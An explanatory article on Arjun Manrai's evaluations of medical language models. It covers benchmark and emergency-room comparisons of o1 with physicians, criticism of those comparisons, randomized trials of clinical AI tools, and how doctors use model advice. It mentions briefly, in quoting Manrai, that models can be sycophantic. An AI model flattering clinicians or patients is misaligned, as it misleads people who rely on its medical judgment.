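# Arjun Manrai on prospective trials and deployment standards for medical language models

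## Who is Arjun Manrai, and what have his tests of medical AI shown?

Arjun Manrai, who goes by Raj, is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. He leads a laboratory that applies machine learning and statistics to medical decisions, from the use of genomic data and blood tests to AI in diagnosis. His degrees are in physics and bioinformatics, and many of his co-authors are physicians. His faculty profile, Harvard Medical School's *Arjun Manrai*, also lists him as a founding deputy editor (now senior deputy editor) of NEJM AI, a journal from the publishers of the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and as co-host of its podcast.

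Much of his recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually test an LLM on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases on which they score models and sometimes physicians. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but once scores get high enough, a benchmark no longer separates better models from worse ones. Researchers call this benchmark saturation.

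A high score also doesn't show what would happen if a hospital used the model. In a retrospective study, researchers use existing records to test what a model would have diagnosed, but the patients have already been treated, so its answers can't help or harm them. Researchers plan a prospective study before the care it measures takes place. The most demanding version is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to use the tool or not. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. The tests Manrai is known for in this field are benchmarks and one retrospective study.

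### The Science paper

The best known of these tests is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* on 30 April. It tested two OpenAI models in six experiments and compared them with physicians. Manrai was a senior author, with Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Jonathan Chen of Stanford. Five of the experiments used o1-preview, an early version released in September 2024, and the sixth used the finished model, o1. Both work through a problem in steps before answering.

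The first experiment used the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), difficult real cases that NEJM publishes and that developers of diagnostic software have used as a test since the 1950s. For all 143 diagnostic cases from 2021 to September 2024, the team asked o1-preview for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. Two internists then compared each list with the true diagnosis. The list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Counting lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis raises the first figure to 97.9%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Other researchers had already tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on 70 of these cases. On those 70, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

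These cases have been published, so some may have been in the model's training data. The team compared the model's accuracy on cases published before and after October 2023, when its training data ends. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59). This is some evidence against memorization, but the percentages fit 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones, and 34 cases are too few to detect a modest effect. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, similarly judged in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that contamination is unlikely, but that only a prospective study would settle the question.

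In the second experiment, the team tested the model on 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme. Each case unfolds in four stages, so there were 80 answers, which graders scored on a ten-point scale for how well a doctor documents the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The model earned a perfect score on 78. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 earned perfect scores on 47 of 80 answers, attending physicians (who have finished their training) on 28 of 80, and residents (who have not) on 16 of 72.

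The scale rewards well-written reasoning, and LLMs are good at writing fluently. The same experiment also measured something closer to patient safety, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that the model named from the first triage information alone. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider at the outset even if they are unlikely. Although the model's reasoning scores were near-perfect, its median on this measure was 0.92, not significantly higher than the result for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The comparison included only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real but moderate advantage.

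Manrai (2025) warned doctors in *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, a lecture at Lowell General Hospital, that a score for the final diagnosis misses many of the skills of clinical reasoning. His group's Dr. CaBot (Buckley et al., 2025) takes the role of the expert discussant in a CPC and presents its reasoning as well as its conclusion. In 62 blinded comparisons with text by human experts, physicians misidentified the source in 46 (74%).

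### The emergency room experiment

The experiment that made headlines used real patients' records. The fullest account of its method is in the preprint posted before journal review, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess. All had come to the emergency room and then been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The Science paper reports on 76 of them.

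For each patient, the team extracted the information available in the record at three decision points. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a doctor must see the patient, this was little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The second set of data came from the emergency doctor's evaluation and included laboratory results and imaging reports. The third came from the admission notes. At each point, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

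Two other internists, Rodman and his co-author Zahir Kanjee, had read each full record, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from zero to five without knowing who or what had written them. Because doctors and models phrase things differently, the team first converted every list to a uniform format with the abbreviations spelled out. The blinding worked. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. This was the only one of the six experiments in which the same blinded graders scored both the model and the doctors. In the rest, the physicians' results came from earlier studies.

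A score of four or five meant the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of patients out of 76.

| Decision point | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

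At triage, the model was ahead of the better internist by nine patients and of the other by thirteen. The usual 95% margin for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.671 and *n* = 76, that is roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate on such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. The physicians' margins are about as wide, and the better one's range overlaps with the model's. The overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, because the model and the physicians judged the same patients, and a paired comparison is more sensitive than two separate ranges. The team's own regression found significant differences at the first two decision points but not at admission.

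The margin accounts only for chance in which patients came in that fortnight, not for the choice of the two doctors. At the second decision point, the two internists differed by seven patients, almost as much as the eight that separated the better one from the model. A different pair might have narrowed or widened the gap.

### From "superhuman" to "performance"

In the preprint, the team reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The Science version has a plainer title and doesn't use the word "superhuman". The emergency room results barely changed. The preprint has 79 patients instead of 76, and triage scores of 65.8% for o1 against 54.4% and 48.1%. The published paper changes the framing, adding passages on the limits of text-only testing, on newer models that had already replaced o1-preview, and on tasks where the gains over earlier models were not robust, such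 as the cannot-miss diagnoses.

The milder wording fits the evidence better. Elsewhere in the paper the model led by a wide margin on treatment decisions, but on six older diagnostic cases its lead over doctors was not statistically significant. Results were more mixed still when the team asked o1-preview how likely a disease was before and after a test result, using five questions that 553 practitioners had answered for an earlier study. In a case of suspected cardiac ischemia, the model did far better than the clinicians. Its median estimate after a positive test was 10.9% and theirs was 70%, against a reference range of 2 to 11%. In a case of suspected urinary tract infection, the model's median estimate after a positive test was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%, though the true probability was at most 8.3%.

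Those 553 people also supply most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the paper's abstract, although 61 of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. In a passage on published cases and vignettes, WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes Manrai telling NPR that the model "outperformed our very large physician baseline". That is a fair description of those tests, but the emergency room comparison was much smaller.

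### What the critics said, and what the authors conceded

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, published the most detailed objection a day after the paper, in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), on her newsletter You Can Know Things. The study compared the model with internists, and no emergency doctor took part. Internists rarely have to diagnose patients from a triage note, whereas emergency physicians do so every shift. She pointed out that the model's advantage disappeared at admission, the stage internists know best. Several headlines had said that AI beat emergency doctors, and NPR corrected its headline on 1 May.

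Her second objection would remain even with a better choice of doctors. An emergency physician who sees a patient with chest pain first wants to know whether the patient has something deadly. If allowed only five diagnoses, the physician will fill the list with dangerous conditions, even improbable ones, and may leave off the harmless condition that turns out to be the cause. The study's scoring would count this as an error. Panthagani would have preferred to see how often the model missed a deadly diagnosis. The only comparable figure in the paper is the cannot-miss result from the virtual patients, where the model had no significant advantage.

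Brodeur and colleagues largely agree with her on this point. They wrote that decisions in the emergency department often centre on triage, immediate management and disposition (where the patient should go next), and they called their experiment a proof of concept. Because the hospital admitted every patient in the sample, the experiment also cannot show how the model would do with patients whom an emergency room sends home, or whether it could tell the two groups apart.

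Panthagani also noted that the model worked from information the emergency team had gathered. Staff had interviewed and examined the patients and chosen the tests, and from the second decision point onward the record included the emergency doctor's own reasoning. The two internists read the same notes, so the comparison was fair, but it tested second opinions and offers little evidence of how a model would perform if it had to start with the patient instead of the notes.

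The study used only text, a limitation Manrai raised himself when he spoke to reporters the day before publication. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, he said that doctors also have to listen to the patient and read X-rays and heart tracings, and that models "can get things wrong" and "can be sycophantic". He rejected the idea that the findings mean AI replaces doctors. He also said that the technology would "reshape medicine", so his caution is about what the study proves rather than where the field is heading.

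Another critic, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the team had published no analysis of where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who do not speak English, and an average over 76 patients at one elite hospital would not show it. The objection stands, and the authors acknowledge that performance may vary for patients and locations they did not study. In a commentary published alongside the paper in Science, Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse raised similar concerns about safety. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), Cornelisse said that accuracy alone, especially on text cases, "does not make a system safe for patients".

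Rodman explained most clearly what the study still shows after these concessions. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that it validates the models' diagnostic performance by showing that their good results hold up on real clinical data and are not an artefact of tidy vignettes. He added that this does not mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". His assessment seems about right. The emergency room records are a good answer to the objection that LLMs only solve cases that editors have cleaned up for teaching.

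### Scores since then, and who should do the scoring

o1-preview was more than a year and a half old when Science printed the results. The authors listed this as a limitation and expected newer models to do as well or better. Scores have kept rising. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system, also in Science. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) described it as an orchestrator that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works toward a diagnosis step by step. Both the system and the generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests, whereas o1 had been given the record. Microsoft AI's "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026) reported that the system was 83% accurate on very hard NEJM cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% accurate on more typical emergency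 cases, compared with 47% for physicians. MAI-DxO also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

This is a harder and more realistic task than writing a list from a finished case file, but it was still a simulation and involved no patient.

A year earlier, Manrai, Rodman, Zwaan and Olson had expressed distrust of such substitutes in a 2025 NEJM AI editorial titled "When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way". They objected to both simulated patients and AI models that grade other models' answers. Both are attractive because volunteers and physician graders are slow and expensive. Experiments by other groups give some idea of the drawbacks.

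*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* is a randomized study in which people consulted an LLM about medical scenarios. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a second LLM playing the patient, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and the right disposition 57.3% of the time, on average better than the real participants. But they were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard, so a developer who tuned a product on them could easily fix the wrong problems. If simulated and human scores had risen in step, the regression coefficient would have been 1. It was 0.33 for users of GPT-4o and 0.31 for users of Llama 3, with margins of error nearly as large as the coefficients.

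AI graders have a different weakness. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, researchers asked several LLMs to mark replies to patients written by clinicians and by a bot built on GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the bot's replies the highest marks, and the researchers suspected that it favoured text from its own architecture. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also preferred the bot's replies on all four criteria, so self-preference cannot be the whole explanation, and using a grader from another company would not have removed the bias.

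The Science paper followed the editorial's principle by having physicians grade the model's answers in the diagnostic and management experiments. But human grading is also noisy. In the emergency room experiment, Rodman and Kanjee gave the same list the same score only 54% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

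## What evidence does he want before clinical use?

Even with perfect graders, a benchmark only measures how good a model's answers are. Manrai wants to know what happens to patients once doctors have those answers. Discussing the Science paper in April 2026, he said the results do not mean AI "will necessarily improve care", and that too little research has examined where and how to deploy it. At the press briefing, according to Harvard Magazine, he said researchers need to "evaluate this technology now and rigorously conduct prospective clinical trials".

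At the same briefing he said that AI models "are also delivering real value and helping patients and doctors today", and he wasn't asking doctors to stop using them in the meantime. But he treats a high score as a reason to run a trial and looks to the trial for evidence of benefit.

### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

For a model to help a patient, its answer must be right and must change what the clinician does, and that change must benefit the patient. The Science paper tested only whether the answers were right.

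The model's right answer makes no difference if the doctor had already thought of it, doesn't read it, or doesn't believe it, but harm results if the doctor drops a correct diagnosis because of a wrong one.

Even a better decision may not lead to better health. Many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, and some patients can't afford the treatment or don't take it. A correct diagnosis can also come with needless tests. Suppose a patient has chest pain from a pulled muscle, and the model ranks that first but also lists a blood clot in the lung. This answer gets full marks on a benchmark, but a cautious doctor may order a scan to rule out the clot. The scan exposes the patient to radiation and may turn up a harmless spot that leads to a biopsy.

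A gain in diagnostic accuracy can shrink quickly before it benefits patients. In an invented example, a model reviews 100 patients and correctly diagnoses 12 whom doctors would have misdiagnosed. If the doctors act on a third of those diagnoses, four patients get different care. If that care prevents a treatment failure in a quarter of them, one patient in the original 100 is better off.

### Which outcomes count, and who chooses them

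A trial's result depends on which outcome the researchers choose to measure, such as deaths, missed diagnoses, time or cost. A tool can improve one of these while making another worse.

Manrai had worked on this problem before the Science paper. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in NEJM with Manrai as senior author, returns to decision analysis, a method researchers brought into medicine in the 1950s. It separates the probability of each possible result from its utility, a number for how much someone values that result. The analyst multiplies the two, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

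A model can estimate the probabilities, but the utilities have to come from people. One way to get them is the standard gamble, in which people choose between living with an illness for certain and taking a gamble that ends in either full health or death. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death gives life with the illness a utility of 0.9. Another patient with the same illness might accept only a 1% risk.

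The review's main example is a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height, whose doctor is considering growth hormone. His hormone level after stimulation is 8, below the usual American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres or nothing. The boy may think that even 2 cm is worth it, while his doctor worries about rare side effects and his insurer worries about the cost.

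The team gave GPT-4 these facts in three separate sessions. It asked the insurer to approve treatment when writing as the boy's endocrinologist, refused when writing as the insurer, and advised him against the injections when writing as his parents. The prompts explain much of the difference, since they told the "endocrinologist" to seek approval and the "parents" to discourage their son. Only the insurer's prompt left the decision open. Still, the example shows that one model can produce a plausible medical case for either side of a dispute. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reported that Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the review and editor-in-chief of NEJM AI, has since used a version of the example to warn that hospitals could end up with tools that serve insurers and administrators instead of patients.

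An accuracy score can't determine whether the boy should have the injections, and neither can a trial until someone decides how to weigh height against side effects and cost.

Judging a tool by its accuracy is already a choice of outcome. The developers of a standard equation for kidney function judged it by how closely it matched measured function, and they adjusted for race because that improved the match. In 2020 major hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force later recommended an equation without race. Yu and colleagues ask developers to make the values behind such choices explicit, but don't say whose values should prevail. They were also already calling for rigorous studies of how AI affects clinicians' decisions and skills in realistic settings.

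### Why outcome trials are so large

The following calculation is an illustration and not Manrai's own. A trial that compares two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, needs roughly this many patients in each arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a trial of a tool that did nothing would still show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that the trial detects the difference if it is real.

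Halving the difference between the proportions roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a rise in diagnostic accuracy from 55% to 67%, about the gap between the better internist and o1 at triage, takes about 255 cases per arm. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 4% to 3%, the difference of one patient in 100 from the example above, takes about 5,300 per arm.

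If the researchers randomize clinicians instead of patients, they need more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information. To account for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 90 patients per clinician, even a ρ of 0.0056 gives a design effect of about 1.5.

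| Change to detect | Patients per arm | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 55% to 67% | 255 | 380 |
| Treatment failure, 4% to 3% | 5,300 | 7,900 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |

### The trial in Kenya

A trial close to what Manrai asks for took place in 2025, without his involvement, at 16 Penda Health primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, describes it as one of the first randomized trials worldwide to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

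Most patients at these clinics see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, rather than a doctor. The team randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 without it. The tool ran GPT-4o in the background while the officer filled in the patient's record. It showed a green signal if it detected no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. Officers could ignore the advice. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the officer was in.

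The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to the clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harms ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. A patient who came back with the same cough therefore counted as much as one who died. Yu and colleagues wanted researchers to make this kind of value judgment explicit.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records. With the tool, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that it contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence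 interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result was not statistically significant.

The AI group had slightly more failures, yet the adjusted result favours the tool. This is probably because chance spread the two groups unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw totals are misleading. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, not the actual count.

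The trial also suggests that the gain was lost partly because officers often didn't fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

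The better records are only weak evidence of better care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The team also checked some specific decisions, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and found no significant differences, although several of these comparisons were small. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in two Nigerian clinics that relied less on paperwork. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers used laboratory tests as a further check.

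AI Consult may still be useful to patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only gives advice. They estimate the effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients in total. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that about 139,000 would be needed for a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for hospitalizations and deaths, so he may have meant those outcomes. The team decided not to extend the trial. They call the tool safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

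Other outcomes may be easier to improve. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. The team ran that analysis after the fact, and it leaves out the other costs of running the system. Jonathan Chen, a senior author of the Science paper who had no part in this trial, told NPR that AI may matter most for "timely and consistent access to medical care", which the trial didn't measure.

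### The earlier Penda study

News reports sometimes pair this trial with an earlier study of an almost identical version of the tool at the same clinic network. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, as part of a quality improvement project that Penda ran with OpenAI. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

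Those are large gains in what clinicians wrote down. When Penda phoned the patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant. In both studies, records improved but patients' health did not clearly change. That fits Manrai's warning, though with outcomes this rare, either study could have missed a modest benefit.

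### A study without a comparison group

Google's conversational system, AMIE, has also moved from simulations to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. Manrai is not an author of this study, but Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman worked on both it and the Science paper.

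Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment.

The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 chats. They stepped in with a clarification or correction in three, according to the paper, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops is encouraging, but when an event hasn't occurred in *n* attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, here 3%. In a clinic with thousands of such chats a year, that would be a lot of patients.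 The sample also left out people whom triage staff had sent to emergency care, anyone with a mental health complaint and anyone who had only a phone to chat on.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). But in 52 cases no test had confirmed that diagnosis, and the doctors who made it had been sent AMIE's list before the visit. If some of them adopted its suggestion, the 90% partly measures AMIE's agreement with itself.

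The researchers also had AMIE write treatment plans, which they showed to neither patients nor doctors. Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. This is some evidence for the worry about needless tests, because it shows that a model can diagnose as well as doctors and still write a worse plan.

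A study like this can show whether patients will complete the chat, whether doctors read the result, and which problems are common enough to appear in 100 attempts. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript, which is useful to know when planning a larger trial. Without a comparison group, though, the study can't show whether the patients were better off than they would have been with an ordinary appointment.

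### Can medicine wait for trials?

The usual complaint about trials of AI is that the model is out of date before the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their findings a "temporal benchmark". Halfway through the Boston study, after 50 patients, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow.

Manrai replied in his April remarks that the pace of change is a reason to start evaluating now. The Kenyan trial suggests another reply, which is not his. Most of the delay came after the last patient had joined. Enrolment took only 12 weeks, but the journal received the paper five months later and took nearly six more to accept it. A newer model also wouldn't necessarily have changed the result much, since officers often disregarded good advice and few patients had a treatment failure to prevent.

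A more serious objection is that diagnostic errors harm people now, and more will be harmed with each year of waiting. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone, and treatment errors in 29,000. If even a small share of those errors cause lasting harm, delay hurts many patients. Rodman told Harvard Magazine that software running in the background on hospital records might catch missed diagnoses before they do damage. But he, too, concluded that the results support more research, not less clinical supervision.

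Nobody yet knows how many of those prevented errors would have hurt a patient, so nobody knows how much harm waiting would do. The best way to find out is a trial, which a health system can run while introducing the tool by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first. Companies aren't waiting for trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, eight days before the Science paper came out, and it is free to verified professionals in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), physicians had reviewed 6,924 conversations beforehand and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The review didn't measure what happened to patients.

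Other researchers would change the trial itself. In 2025, Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu proposed "dynamic deployment", in which a hospital keeps updating the system while it is in use and continuously measures the results. This suits software that changes every few months much better than a trial of one frozen version. It still needs a comparison group, because patients, staff and seasons also change over those months, and an improvement might have nothing to do with the AI. If the hospital keeps randomizing clinicians throughout, dynamic deployment is compatible with what Manrai is asking for. But when failures are as rare as they were in Kenya, no single version would be in use long enough to be judged separately, and the hospital would learn only whether a regularly updated assistant helps.

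## What happens when doctors work with the model?

The clinical officers in Kenya fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that a panel reviewed, although most of the advice was sound. Testing the model alone can't predict how often clinicians will follow its advice. How well a doctor does with a model depends on which cases each would get wrong alone, and on whose answer the doctor chooses when they disagree.

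Suppose the doctor and the model each name one diagnosis, and the doctor then decides between them. The doctor's accuracy with the model is

*accuracy with model* = *accuracy alone* + *r* × *x* − *w* × *y*

Here *x* is the share of cases that only the model gets right, and *r* is how often the doctor accepts its answer in those cases. *y* is the share that only the doctor gets right, and *w* is how often the doctor gives up the correct diagnosis in those cases. A low *r* means doctors under-use good advice, and a high *w* means they rely on the model too much.

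In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the doctor and the model both get 60 right, only the model gets another 25 right, and only the doctor gets another 10 right. The model alone therefore gets 85 right and the doctor alone gets 70. If the doctor sees the model's answers, accepts 8 of its 25 corrections, and drops 5 of the 10 diagnoses that only the doctor had right, the doctor gets 73 right. A doctor who always deferred to the model would get 85 right, and one who always knew which answer to trust would get 95.

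A benchmark measures only how the model performs without a doctor. In the Science paper, Manrai and his co-authors wrote that their study "reflects only model performance", and Brodeur and colleagues called for "human-computer interaction studies" as well as prospective trials. Interaction studies examine how people use a tool, and researchers can run them on written cases in a few weeks, with no risk to patients. They can also help explain a disappointing trial by showing whether the advice was bad or the doctors ignored it.

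### Two trials with GPT-4

Two randomized trials had already put doctors and GPT-4 together. Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen worked on both, Manrai on neither.

In the diagnostic trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, each physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group a physician was in.

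Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

GPT-4 could have raised the physicians' scores a great deal, but it made almost no difference. All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had consulted it. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* reported that many disagreed with the model's diagnosis or didn't take it into account. But some may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%, because they had no training in how to prompt the model, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds.

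Chen told Stanford HAI that another possible reason is that doctors who feel they have the diagnosis don't "waste time or space" explaining it. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, no more than one good next step, so a terse doctor could be right and still score poorly. Doctors using GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of getting the final diagnosis right, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8. The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain in correct final diagnoses, which matter most to patients.

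The other trial tested management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient rather than diagnosing the disease. These decisions often have no single right answer. An immediate biopsy may be right for a 2 cm lung nodule if the patient is unlikely to come back, but repeat scans may be enough if the patient has a short time to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five such cases and revealed the information in stages.

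In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 had a mean score of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so physicians with access came within a point of the model's own score. In the diagnostic trial, they had scored only 2 points higher than unaided physicians, although GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher.

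The physicians used the advice well but didn't add anything measurable to it. If they had contributed knowledge that the model lacked, the combination should have beaten the model alone. It may still have been modestly better, since the comparison used only 25 answers from GPT-4 and the interval ran from 9 points worse to about 7 points better. Written cases also remove one of a doctor's main advantages, knowing the patient.

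A third experiment had results between those of the other two. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 internists and a Google model on 302 cases from clinicopathological conferences. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), doctors working alone listed the correct diagnosis among their top ten in 44.4% of cases, doctors working with the model did so in 51.7%, and the model alone did so in 59.1%.

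### The Science paper reuses the cases

Brodeur, Manrai and their colleagues later gave both sets of cases to o1-preview and compared its answers with the scores from the Goh trials. The table shows the medians they reported.

| Cases | o1-preview alone | GPT-4 alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management (5) | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Landmark diagnostic (6) | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

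The physicians' management scores here are the same ones reported in the original trial, but they look lower because the Science paper used medians (41% and 34%) and the trial's main result used means (43.0% and 35.7%). A few high scores raise a mean but barely change a median. Both papers report medians for the diagnostic cases, so those figures match.

On management, o1-preview scored about 42 points higher than the physicians who had GPT-4 (interval 32 to 52). On the landmark cases, it scored an estimated 20 points higher than the unaided physicians, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9 (P = 0.055). Its lead over physicians with GPT-4 was not significant either. The original trial had found a smaller lead for GPT-4, 16 points, to be significant, probably because Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on each case, whereas the team collected only one answer per case from o1-preview,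 six in all. Six answers are too few to establish a 20-point lead, but the lack of significance is not evidence that the model and the doctors were equal.

Physicians from earlier studies are a weak comparison for o1-preview. They answered between November 2023 and April 2024 under time pressure, typing answers to up to five or six cases in an hour. Different graders scored o1-preview's management answers later, without physicians' answers mixed in, and may have been more generous than the original graders.

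The physicians who scored 41% also had GPT-4, not o1-preview. Comparing their score with 89% therefore compares doctors using an older model with a newer model on its own, and doesn't show that doctors would score only 41% with o1-preview. They might have scored 45% or 80% with it.

### Do the scoring rubrics reward long answers?

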